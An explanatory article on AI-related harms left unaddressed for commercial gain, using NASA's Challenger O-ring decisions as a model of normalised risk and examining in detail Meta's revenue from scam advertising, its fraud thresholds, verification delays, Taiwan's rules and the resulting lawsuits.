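# AI harms that go unaddressed because they serve commercial or strategic interests

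## How a harm can go unaddressed because someone gains from it

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) persist even though people who could reduce them know about them, and sometimes those people gain from the delay. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and uses AI to choose the advertisements each user sees. In late 2024 it projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the projection in November 2025 from internal company documents, in an article that appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. He also found that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements. A spokesperson said that Meta aggressively fights fraud and scams, according to NewsNation's *Leaked documents show Meta makes billions from scam ads, report says*.

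An *unaddressed harm* is one that those able to reduce it leave largely as it is. They may tolerate it, exempt it from rules, put off acting, or never measure it. A harm that stays about as large as before is still unaddressed, even if money is spent on it.

A company has a *commercial interest* in a harm when leaving it in place brings revenue, users, speed or lower costs. A government has a *strategic interest* when leaving it in place improves its military, intelligence, economic or geopolitical position. Each interest is what the company or government gains from the harm continuing, which is usually much less than what it gains from the product. For example, a carmaker's interest in a dangerous fuel tank is only the money it saves by not fitting a better one.

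AI harms often fall on people outside the transaction that causes them, which economists call an *externality*. When a platform sells ad space to a fraudster, both gain, while the person who loses her savings had no part in the sale. Regulation is a common answer to externalities, but it can leave harms unaddressed. A *regulatory gap* exists where no rule covers a harm, an exemption removes the harm from a rule, or the rule is not yet in effect or not enforced. *Regulatory capture* is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. Capture can produce a gap, but a gap can also arise because a legislature did not foresee a product, so a gap alone does not prove capture.

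Harms stay unaddressed in four ways, each of which leaves different evidence. In the first, nobody measures the harm, so an outsider can hardly accuse a company of ignoring the figures. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 *AI incidents*, or recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. She lists harms that such a database cannot easily record because they rarely happen as single events, such as the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

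In other cases the organisation has the figure and carries on, as Meta's projection suggests. Sometimes a rule exists, but an exemption or a distant start date means it doesn't cover the harm. Anyone can read the exemption or date in the statute, though the reasons for it may be harder to find. Attention may also go elsewhere. The AI Incident Database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it therefore overrepresents whatever grabs attention or fits a current debate. She suspects that it undercounts "integration harm", the unintended damage from using a system in a particular setting.

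### How O-ring damage became normal at NASA

Toleration is the hardest of these for the people involved to notice, because they may not think they are tolerating anything. *Normalisation* is the process by which people come to accept as routine a harm they once thought unacceptable. The best-known study of it is not about AI.

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decisions behind the launch back through almost ten years of engineering paperwork. She had been looking for an organisation that broke its own rules and thought NASA was one, but she "found something completely different" in the archives, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

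The problem was in the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 pressure test, the joints bent open, although the designers had calculated that they would bend shut. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

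On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inch. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes the response to this and later cases as the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk. They examined the recovered booster, found and fixed a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, and used tests and calculations to satisfy themselves that the joint could bear such damage. Then they recorded the risk as acceptable and recommended flying, and the shuttle returned safely. When another damaged ring turned up, they judged it against their analysis of the earlier cases, and so they came to accept more damage.

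The reasoning for accepting the damage became thin. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test had shown a ring holding pressure with 0.095 inch missing. Reviewers accepted that margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint, where the booster's exhaust nozzle meets its casing, lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, leaving only the backup ring to hold the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which meant the problem had to be raised at every pre-flight review, but he waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

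Thiokol and NASA blamed the April failure on a leak test whose pressure had been too low to reveal a bad seal, so they raised it. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes let the gas through. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints increased from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with ring damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organisations told the Presidential Commission that they had understood the connection.

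By a count from the commission's flight-by-flight table, O-rings in the boosters' segment or nozzle joints came back damaged or marked by heat on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen. (The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so nobody inspected them.) Vaughan writes that the damage looked random because most launches had no booster anomalies. Most launches did have undamaged segment joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, with damage on seven of the 23 inspected flights. But when nozzle joints are included, fourteen of the 23 had damage, including most flights from 1984 onwards.

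Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody halted shuttle flights over the booster problem. The first is the schedule. NASA had won Congress over to the shuttle by promising that frequent flights with paying cargo would largely cover its cost, so the engineers could not easily ask for a long halt to run more tests. Vaughan notes in *System Effects*, a later chapter, that NASA did halt flights for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct. Ambiguous problems, which the vehicle seemed to survive, had to wait. The second reason is what she calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers depended on the booster team's own summaries, so they could challenge only what that team showed them.

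On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA managers attacked the analysis, and Thiokol's managers went off the line and reversed the advice. Everyone had access to the temperatures of all the earlier flights, but nobody had put them on one chart. The people on the call had looked only at the damaged flights, whose temperatures showed no pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage in the segment joints, compared with three of twenty at 66°F or above, and Challenger's joint temperature was 31°F.

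Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, called the decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as replying that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the analysis and the safe returns had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. When she checked the supposed rule violations, she found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and she concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

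The record supports her on rules and intent, but less well on the question of warning. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president that a failure in a segment joint could kill people. That October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!". Following the rules was also easier because they could be waived. A 1977 rule required critical systems to survive a single failure. When NASA accepted that the backup ring might not hold, it waived the requirement for that joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

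NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam insulation, another defect that its engineers had seen for years and come to accept. Vaughan, who worked on that investigation, argues that replacing people had not changed the organisation's structure or budget pressures.

### Getting used to what industry takes

The engineers in that story grew used to damage in their own machine. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog (2024), a law professor at Boston University, applies a similar idea to the public. He makes three statements about AI: industry will take everything it can, people will get used to it, and companies will do it for everyone's benefit. The last is the lie, he says, because companies build the tools to serve themselves, even though people will get some benefits.

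Hartzog describes a "technology normalisation cycle" that starts when a company announces something many people find creepy, such as emotion recognition in job interviews or chatbots as therapists. Critics object, and the company reassures them but carries on. People adjust, and lawmakers perhaps add a procedural hurdle like an impact assessment. The cycle then repeats with the next tool. Drawing on Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee, Hartzog says people adjust because they stop noticing what is everywhere and take other people's use of a thing as a sign that it is all right.

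The argument is most persuasive about law. Privacy law often protects what people reasonably expect to stay private. But people who live among cameras expect less privacy, so the law protects less, and the next intrusion is judged against that lower expectation. Something similar happened with the O-rings, where past outcomes also became the standard for what was acceptable.

Hartzog concedes that some feared technologies turned out to be welcome, among them caller ID, turn-by-turn directions and Facebook's News Feed. He replies that people getting used to something does not make it harmless, and that they get used to it through mental processes they barely notice, before they have had a chance to deliberate. That seems right, but habituation is not evidence of harm either, so each case needs its own evidence. He also repeats a point from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, that lawmakers who step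 in early may misjudge a technology, while those who wait find it is already part of daily life. A rule can therefore come late even when lawmakers acted in good faith.

His claim that data collection only ever grows looks too strong given his own evidence. Google held back from adding facial recognition to its services, and Facebook shut down the system that tagged friends in photos and deleted more than a billion face prints. But Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead with face search, and one company's restraint does little for the public when another can take the business.

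Hartzog's cycle differs from Vaughan's case mainly in who profits. Nobody profited from O-ring erosion, and the engineers Vaughan studied would gladly have flown without it. In Hartzog's cycle, people get used to something that makes the company money. The company's own managers need not have got used to it, and may see it clearly while everyone else adapts.

NASA did gain from keeping to the schedule, and Vaughan thinks this pressure shaped what seemed reasonable to people before they began to weigh anything. So an organisation can gain from leaving a danger in place while its staff believe they are being careful. She contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the harm and decides that the gain is worth it. Such managers do exist, and she cites executives who admitted knowing that their price-fixing was illegal, and papers in which Ford set the cost of redesigning its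 Pinto car against a price for the lives the change would save. But she also reports that a 1989 review by Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. That result may not carry over to companies with revenue at stake.

### Four questions and the innocent explanations

A fine may change the conduct of an organisation that knowingly weighs a harm against its own gain, but have little effect on people who believe that what they are doing is safe. The inaction may also have had nothing to do with anyone's interests. Four questions help to tell these cases apart: did the organisation know about the harm, was a workable remedy available, did it gain from inaction, and did its conduct change when its incentives changed? The answers have to rule out ignorance, technical difficulty, honest disagreement about the evidence, and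 benefits that outweigh the harm before the inaction can be attributed to self-interest.

It is hard to establish who knew what in a large organisation. Ebeling knew about the O-rings, yet James Beggs, who had been NASA's administrator, told investigators that he had no specific concerns about them. To rule out ignorance, the evidence should show that somebody with the authority to act had the information. Even then, it matters whether they had the finding itself or only the scattered data, as with the temperatures.

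Some fixes are technically harder than others. In August 1985 Thiokol sent NASA 43 design concepts for fixing the segment joints. Some long-term fixes would have taken several years, but a Thiokol supervisor was urging simple short-term ones, such as thicker shims to tighten the joint. Technical difficulty explains why a permanent repair was slow, but not why NASA kept flying in the meantime.

When a harm goes unaddressed, honest disagreement is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Marshall and Thiokol argued from 1977 about how far the joint opened, and there is no reason to think either side was pretending. In 1985 they agreed on a "referee" test to settle the question, but it was still unfinished when Challenger made its last flight. An organisation that gains from delay has little reason to hurry such a test, so it helps to find out whether anyone paid for the study that would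 have settled the dispute, and how soon.

Many useful things injure some people, and accepting that can be reasonable when the benefits outweigh the harm. It helps to check whether the benefit depends on the harm, since people may enjoy a social network a great deal without its scam advertisements. It also helps to check whether the people harmed share in the benefit, because they often do not when the harm is an externality.

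The fact that an organisation gains from leaving a harm unaddressed proves very little about its motives, since almost any organisation saves money by not fixing something. It is better evidence if the organisation acts differently once its incentives change. If a company fixes a problem within weeks of a lawsuit, using methods it already had, technical difficulty was probably not the obstacle. But senior managers may have first heard of the problem through the lawsuit, or it may have frightened them into dropping something useful. If the company changes nothing, incentives may still be the reason, because the penalty may have been too small.

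A company can knowingly earn money from a harmful product even though a shortage of data is what delays the repair. Suppose that a company sells hospitals software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The software misses 4 tumours in 100 in most patients, but 12 in 100 in people with a rare lung disease. The company knows this and goes on selling, but only 60 confirmed scans from such patients exist. When its engineers retrain the software on them, the misses fall to 10 in 100, but false alarms double for everybody else. The company warns the hospitals and pays clinics to collect more scans. A regulator threatens a fine, but the error rate stays the same because the company can't buy the scans it needs at any price. Two years later there are enough scans, and the misses drop to 5 in 100.

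Outsiders rarely see the documents they would need to tell that company from a cynical one. Hoffmann has the same problem separating intended from unintended harm, because judging the borderline cases would require knowing how developers made their decisions, and that information is generally not available. The cases that follow, from scam advertising to military targeting, have enough of a public record to apply the four questions, whether in internal papers, court filings, investigations, statutes or companies' published promises. They include harms that companies or governments dealt with quickly, because failures alone could not show that interests caused the failures.

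A selection like this overrepresents companies whose internal documents leaked or came out in court, and those companies are not necessarily worse than their competitors. They may even have looked harder for problems. For example, Reuters could report Meta's estimate of its scam revenue only because somebody at Meta had made one.

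## Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Advertisers buy space on Facebook and Instagram in automated auctions, and AI is involved at three stages. Meta's generative tool, Advantage+ Creative, can rewrite an advertisement and make new pictures for it. Another model estimates how likely the advertiser is to be committing fraud. Once the advertisement is running, a *recommender system* chooses who sees it by predicting what each user will respond to. Meta's staff noted in internal documents that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest.

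Horwitz tested Meta's Advantage+ rewriting tool and its fraud checks in November 2025 for a Reuters article. He invented a cryptocurrency business and wrote an advertisement asking people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He placed it through agencies that resell accounts from Meta's Chinese partners, and told the agencies he meant to break Meta's rules. Advantage+ suggested ten new versions, some with AI-generated people. One asked "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from "our proven system". Meta's platform offered to run all ten and spend his budget on whichever did best.

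Horwitz rejected the new versions because some made false claims, and ran his own. Meta's review began approving his advertisements within 20 minutes. More than 20,000 people saw them in a week and over three dozen wrote to him, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Neither the tool nor the review stopped his offer, although it was a very crude investment fraud. This was one reporter's test with a budget of about $300, so it cannot establish how often the tool embellishes real scams. When he showed Meta that some of its listed partner agencies openly offered to break its rules, the company deleted the list and said it was reviewing the programme.

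### Meta's own estimates

The documents came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams and covered about four years. The $16 billion projection, 10.1% of revenue for 2024, included illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as scams. Staff also estimated that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from a narrower category, "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. They estimated that users saw 15 billion of these a day.

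Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. The company also said fraud made up less than 10% of revenue, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Stone may well be right about the 10.1%, but neither statement corrects the $7 billion figure.

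In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a plan for a "moderate" approach that concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to move soon. After the meeting, the executives in charge set targets for reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Because Meta was growing, the money would fall more slowly than the share. The company's revenue in 2025 was nearly $201 billion, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement from a law firm suing Meta on behalf of a Californian county. A 7.3% share of that would be about $14.7 billion.

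Ignorance explains little here. Before the Challenger disaster, the engineers' worst fears never reached the head of NASA, but the responsible executives at Meta had an estimate of the harm. They planned for more than half of it, measured as a share of revenue, to remain three years later.

Meta (2026) reports removing more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. Stone had also said that user reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% over 18 months. These figures reflect real efforts, but they are poor measures of how many scam advertisements remain. Removals rise when fraudsters post more, as well as when moderators work harder. Platformer cites 415 million scam advertisements that Google removed in 2024, but adds that no platform publishes how common scams are. User reports can fall because people give up on reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff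 estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

### The 95% threshold

Reuters reported that Meta's systems ban an advertiser only when they estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold can keep advertising but have to pay more to win an auction, a surcharge Meta calls a "penalty bid".

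A simple model shows what such a threshold implies. Suppose a company bans an advertiser whenever the expected loss from keeping it is greater than the expected loss from banning it. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *F* the company's loss from keeping a fraudster, and *H* its loss from banning an honest advertiser. The company bans when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

At the threshold, where *p* is 0.95, the two sides are equal, so 0.95*F* = 0.05*H* and *H* is 19 times *F*. Meta therefore weighs a wrongful ban 19 times as heavily as a missed fraudster. If the model accurately scores 100 advertisers at 90%, 90 of them are fraudsters, and Meta keeps selling ads to all 100 rather than ban the ten honest ones.

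*F* counts only Meta's own losses, not the savings that victims lose. If banning an honest advertiser costs Meta $1,900 in future profit, a 95% threshold implies that missing a fraudster costs it $100. If a law made Meta repay victims, and this raised the average cost of a missed fraudster to $1,900, the same reasoning would lower the threshold to 50%.

Meta may have chosen the threshold without doing this calculation. Someone may have picked 95% because it is a familiar number, and the model's scores may not match how often advertisers turn out to be fraudulent. Wrongful bans are also serious, since a small shop that sells through Instagram can lose most of its customers overnight. Meta's alternative to a ban is a surcharge, and if that drives off most fraudsters, failing to ban one does less damage on average and a high threshold is easier to defend.

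Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after its introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. That counts against the idea that Meta designed it to make money, but Meta's staff also recorded that higher prices on the remaining scam advertisements would offset part of the lost revenue. Meta also imposed the surcharge on some advertisers it had good reason to drop. In 2024, it found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 customers, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it charged the firm more in response. Meta says it later cut ties with the firm.

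Meta's treatment of repeat offenders fits the model well. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Banning a big spender by mistake costs Meta more, so *H* is larger. But a fraudulent big spender also reaches more victims, which should lead Meta to block it sooner.

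In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit equaled about 4% of the $3.5 billion that higher-risk scam advertisements brought in over six months, and it also covered revenue lost by blocking honest advertisements by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

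### Fines and the cost of checking identities

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from those it thought carried "higher legal risk", so the largest fine it expected was less than eight weeks of that income. In a November 2024 document, staff concluded that the income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The document also records that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that waiting for regulation is not company policy.

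However, the comparison overstates what Meta gains. When Meta removes a scam advertisement, it can sell the space to the next bidder, so it loses only the difference between the two prices. Meta would therefore have earned some of the $3.5 billion anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much, but revenue fell only slightly after the surcharge, which suggests that it may be much of the total.

The main remedy in dispute is *advertiser verification*, an identity check on everyone who buys an advertisement. Without this check, a banned fraudster can open a new account. Meta has required identity documents for political advertising in the United States since 2018. Google announced plans in 2020 to verify all its advertisers and has now verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff thought they could introduce universal checks in any country in less than six weeks.

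They put the worldwide cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of Meta's total revenue, from advertisers who would not pass. Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, so the lost revenue could have reached $7.9 billion and the total first-year cost $9.9 billion. Refusing was cheaper for Meta, even with $1 billion in fines.

Counting victims' losses changes the calculation. Fraudsters would not keep paying for advertisements that brought in less than they cost, so victims of the higher-risk scams must be losing at least $7 billion a year, and probably much more. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. If that held worldwide, it would save people at least $2 billion a year, which would cover the cost of the checks within the first year. The $7.9 billion is harder to assess because only part of it comes from fraudsters. Losing that part would hurt only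 Meta, leaving aside the fraudsters themselves. The rest would come from honest businesses that could not or would not prove who they were, and their loss is a real cost.

Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside other tools that do more. A cut of 29% supports his first point. But an identity check can be worth its cost without stopping every scam, and Meta's own staff wrote that such checks are "commonly understood to be effective".

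Meta calculated that if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses, the bill could reach $9.3 billion, more than it earned from higher-risk scams worldwide.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta has shown that it can cut banned advertising quickly. China bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise there to foreigners. In 2024 those companies spent more than $18 billion. Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters found that Meta traced about 19% of this money to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a special team with stronger tools, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

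Late that year, after what one document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. The company also shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen from 9% back to about 16%, a difference of about $1.3 billion a year based on 2024 sales.

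Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone later added that Meta had dropped its goal of raising Chinese advertisements to the standard of those from other countries so that it could focus on the worst harms worldwide. A shortage of staff could explain why the team closed, but not why Meta lifted the freeze to "unlock" revenue, since the freeze took little effort to maintain. Half of the advertising from the newly admitted agencies broke Meta's safety rules, and Meta restored the freeze before the end of the year.

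Meta kept other protections for its Chinese partners. When its software flags an ordinary customer's advertisement, Meta often removes it immediately. Flagged advertisements from the 11 large Chinese agencies stay up until a human checks them, which can take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, more than three-quarters of it from accounts with this protection. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that the sales side had no objection. Stone said that those figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

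The share might not have stayed at 9% even if the crackdown had continued. It ran for only about six months, and staff expected banned advertisers to return through other accounts. But technical difficulty cannot explain why the share rose again, because Meta stopped using methods that were working.

### Cleaner searches and slower rules

In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all advertisers. Japanese officials were judging the company partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams there, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what looked fraudulent. They described the aim as making scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Soon they were going days without finding any scams. A prominent Japanese legislator said that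 fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification requirement.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms, and fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. Meta did remove them, which benefited the people who would have seen them. But fewer scams in the search results means fewer overall only if the searches are a fair sample. Once Meta had removed the scams that appeared under officials' search terms, the results were no longer good evidence about other advertisements. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

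Meta later used the method in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and elsewhere, as part of what staff called a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules. Under the playbook, Meta announces a voluntary scheme to the regulator a year before a rule is due and asks for time to see how it works. Six months later, it makes the checks compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers to gain more time. If the rule still comes, staff are to "keep engaging with regulator on extension". In Hong Kong, staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that it contained no new commitments. The Hong Kong regulators told Reuters that they had no power to require verification themselves.

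Stone disputed that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation. Trying a voluntary scheme before a compulsory one is often sensible, and companies ask for extensions all the time. But this plan is hard to read as caution, because Meta already had its evidence on verification and could have introduced verification in six weeks.

### What happened when Taiwan threatened large fines

In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. Meta was given more time to comply at its request, but still did not satisfy regulators. In July 2024 Taiwan enacted the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which put advertising platforms under the supervision of its digital ministry, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. Platforms now had to verify every advertiser, and regulators told Meta they would fine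 it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers ahead of the deadlines.

The fines Taiwan later collected were tiny. In May 2025, Meta paid NT$1 million (about $33,000) for failing to disclose who was behind advertisements, the first penalty under the new rules, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues* reports a second fine of NT$15 million for 23 similar cases. In August, Taiwan fined Meta NT$2.5 million for missing a 24-hour deadline for removals. Meta had removed 95% of the reported advertisements in time and missed the rest partly because the city of Taipei had sent its findings on paper, the Taipei Times reports. The fines for 2025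 totaled about $590,000. Meta had been selling about $342 million a year of rule-breaking advertisements in Taiwan, so the fines it paid can hardly have mattered, and it responded instead to those it would have faced if it had done nothing.

Requiring verification in some places but not others is close to a *natural experiment*, in which events change conditions in one place and leave others alone, so that a comparison can suggest cause and effect. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. The ministry detected 77,484 high-risk investment advertisements a week at the peak in 2024 and about 388 a week in June 2026. Meta, by contrast, found that verification reduced scam advertisements by at most 29% in the places that required it.

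Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam advertisements in general. The ministry counted two types of scam and compared later weeks with the worst week on record, which makes any fall look bigger. The ministry also credits other measures that began around the same time, including its own AI system for scanning Meta's advertisements and a website where the public can report them. Banks and police were also acting against scams. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence research centre DKI APCSS, reports that the number of suspicious bank accounts fell from 150,000 to under 1,000 after Taiwan introduced AI detection tools. Some fraudsters seem to have moved from advertisements to ordinary posts. The Taiwanese technology site Kocpc describes criminals luring people with posts about cheap farm produce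 on Threads, another Meta platform.

The 29% is therefore the better estimate of what identity checks do alone. The 96% shows what a determined government can do to one kind of scam when it uses every measure at once. Even so, investment scams are among the costliest for victims, and a 96% fall over two years is too large to be due only to the choice of a peak week.

Some of the harm avoided in Taiwan moved to other countries. Many fraudsters choose several countries when they buy an advertisement, and if Taiwan is closed to them, Meta's system shows the advertisement more often in the rest. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well." When Horwitz tested the system with an unverified account, it would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore but accepted Britain, India and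 Brazil. The rerouting also makes the comparison between Taiwan and other countries slightly less reliable, because a country that receives Taiwan's scams no longer accurately shows what would have happened in Taiwan without the law.

Meta's analysts concluded that unless the company verified advertisers everywhere, it would only move scams elsewhere. Meta planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement, and then cancelled it. Staff recorded that the leadership had changed its mind but gave no reason.

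Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and about 70% by late 2025. In March 2026, four months after the first Reuters article, Meta said the share would reach 90% by the end of the year. The timing suggests that publicity and the threat of regulation had some effect, although the share was already rising. Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. The effect of the plan depends heavily on whether Meta identifies these businesses correctly. By Meta's own account, fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, so in principle all of it could come from advertisers that Meta does not verify.

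### The lawsuits and Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle to most attempts to hold Meta liable for scam advertisements. It stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else provided. On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on Section 230 in two cases and reached opposite conclusions.

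Both cases arose from "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters persuade people to buy a cheap share, then sell their own holdings at the inflated price and leave the buyers with almost nothing. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims had followed advertisements to WhatsApp groups that pushed the shares of a Chinese education company. According to the complaint, the fraudsters had used Meta's tools to produce at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring a well-known Bank of America strategist. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied the content. Seeborg disagreed, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length. Section 230 did not protect the company if it had written part of the fraud, and Seeborg, citing Horwitz's test, wrote of the "paycheck to paycheck" text that "it was all Meta".

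Meta also said that it had not known what was in the advertisements, because software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and that this did not excuse its ignorance. Goldman (2026), a law professor, considers this reasoning too hasty in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, and thinks a court should work out when a machine's scan amounts to knowledge on the company's part. His objection is reasonable for any single advertisement that no employee saw. It matters less for Meta's overall conduct, because its staff had estimated the total.

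In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two Florida financial advisers sued after fraudsters used their likenesses, arguing that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraud. Judge Seeborg held that targeting tools are "content neutral" and that Section 230 protected Meta. He distinguished writing a scam from recommending it. Victims may therefore have no claim against Meta for repeatedly recommending scams to them, even though the recommender system seeks out the people most likely to fall for scams.

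The March ruling only let the *Bouck* victims continue their case, since a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true. They had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements. That argument ended their case in June, because a 1998 federal act bars class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy shares. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits, over nearly $30 million in losses, for the same reason, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

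The Florida advisers amended their complaint and dropped their claims about the advertisements. They now accept that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp chats, a concession Meta calls "fatal" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At a later hearing, the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

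Other plaintiffs, Facebook users who lost money to fake advertisements, are asking a federal appeals court to revive a contract suit based on Meta's terms of service. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's reply that it never promised the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading item from its users. No company could block every such item, but Meta did halve banned advertising from China in six months. Consumer groups argued in an August brief that knowingly helping scam advertisements breaks Meta's commitment to remove harmful content, according to a summary by NCLC (2026), one of the groups.

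Public authorities have also begun to sue Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, followed in May 2026. The county alleges that Meta's platforms contributed to more than $2.5 billion in losses for Californians in 2024, according to BLB&G, and seeks restitution, penalties and a court order to stop the conduct. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss how Meta protects Rhode Islanders.

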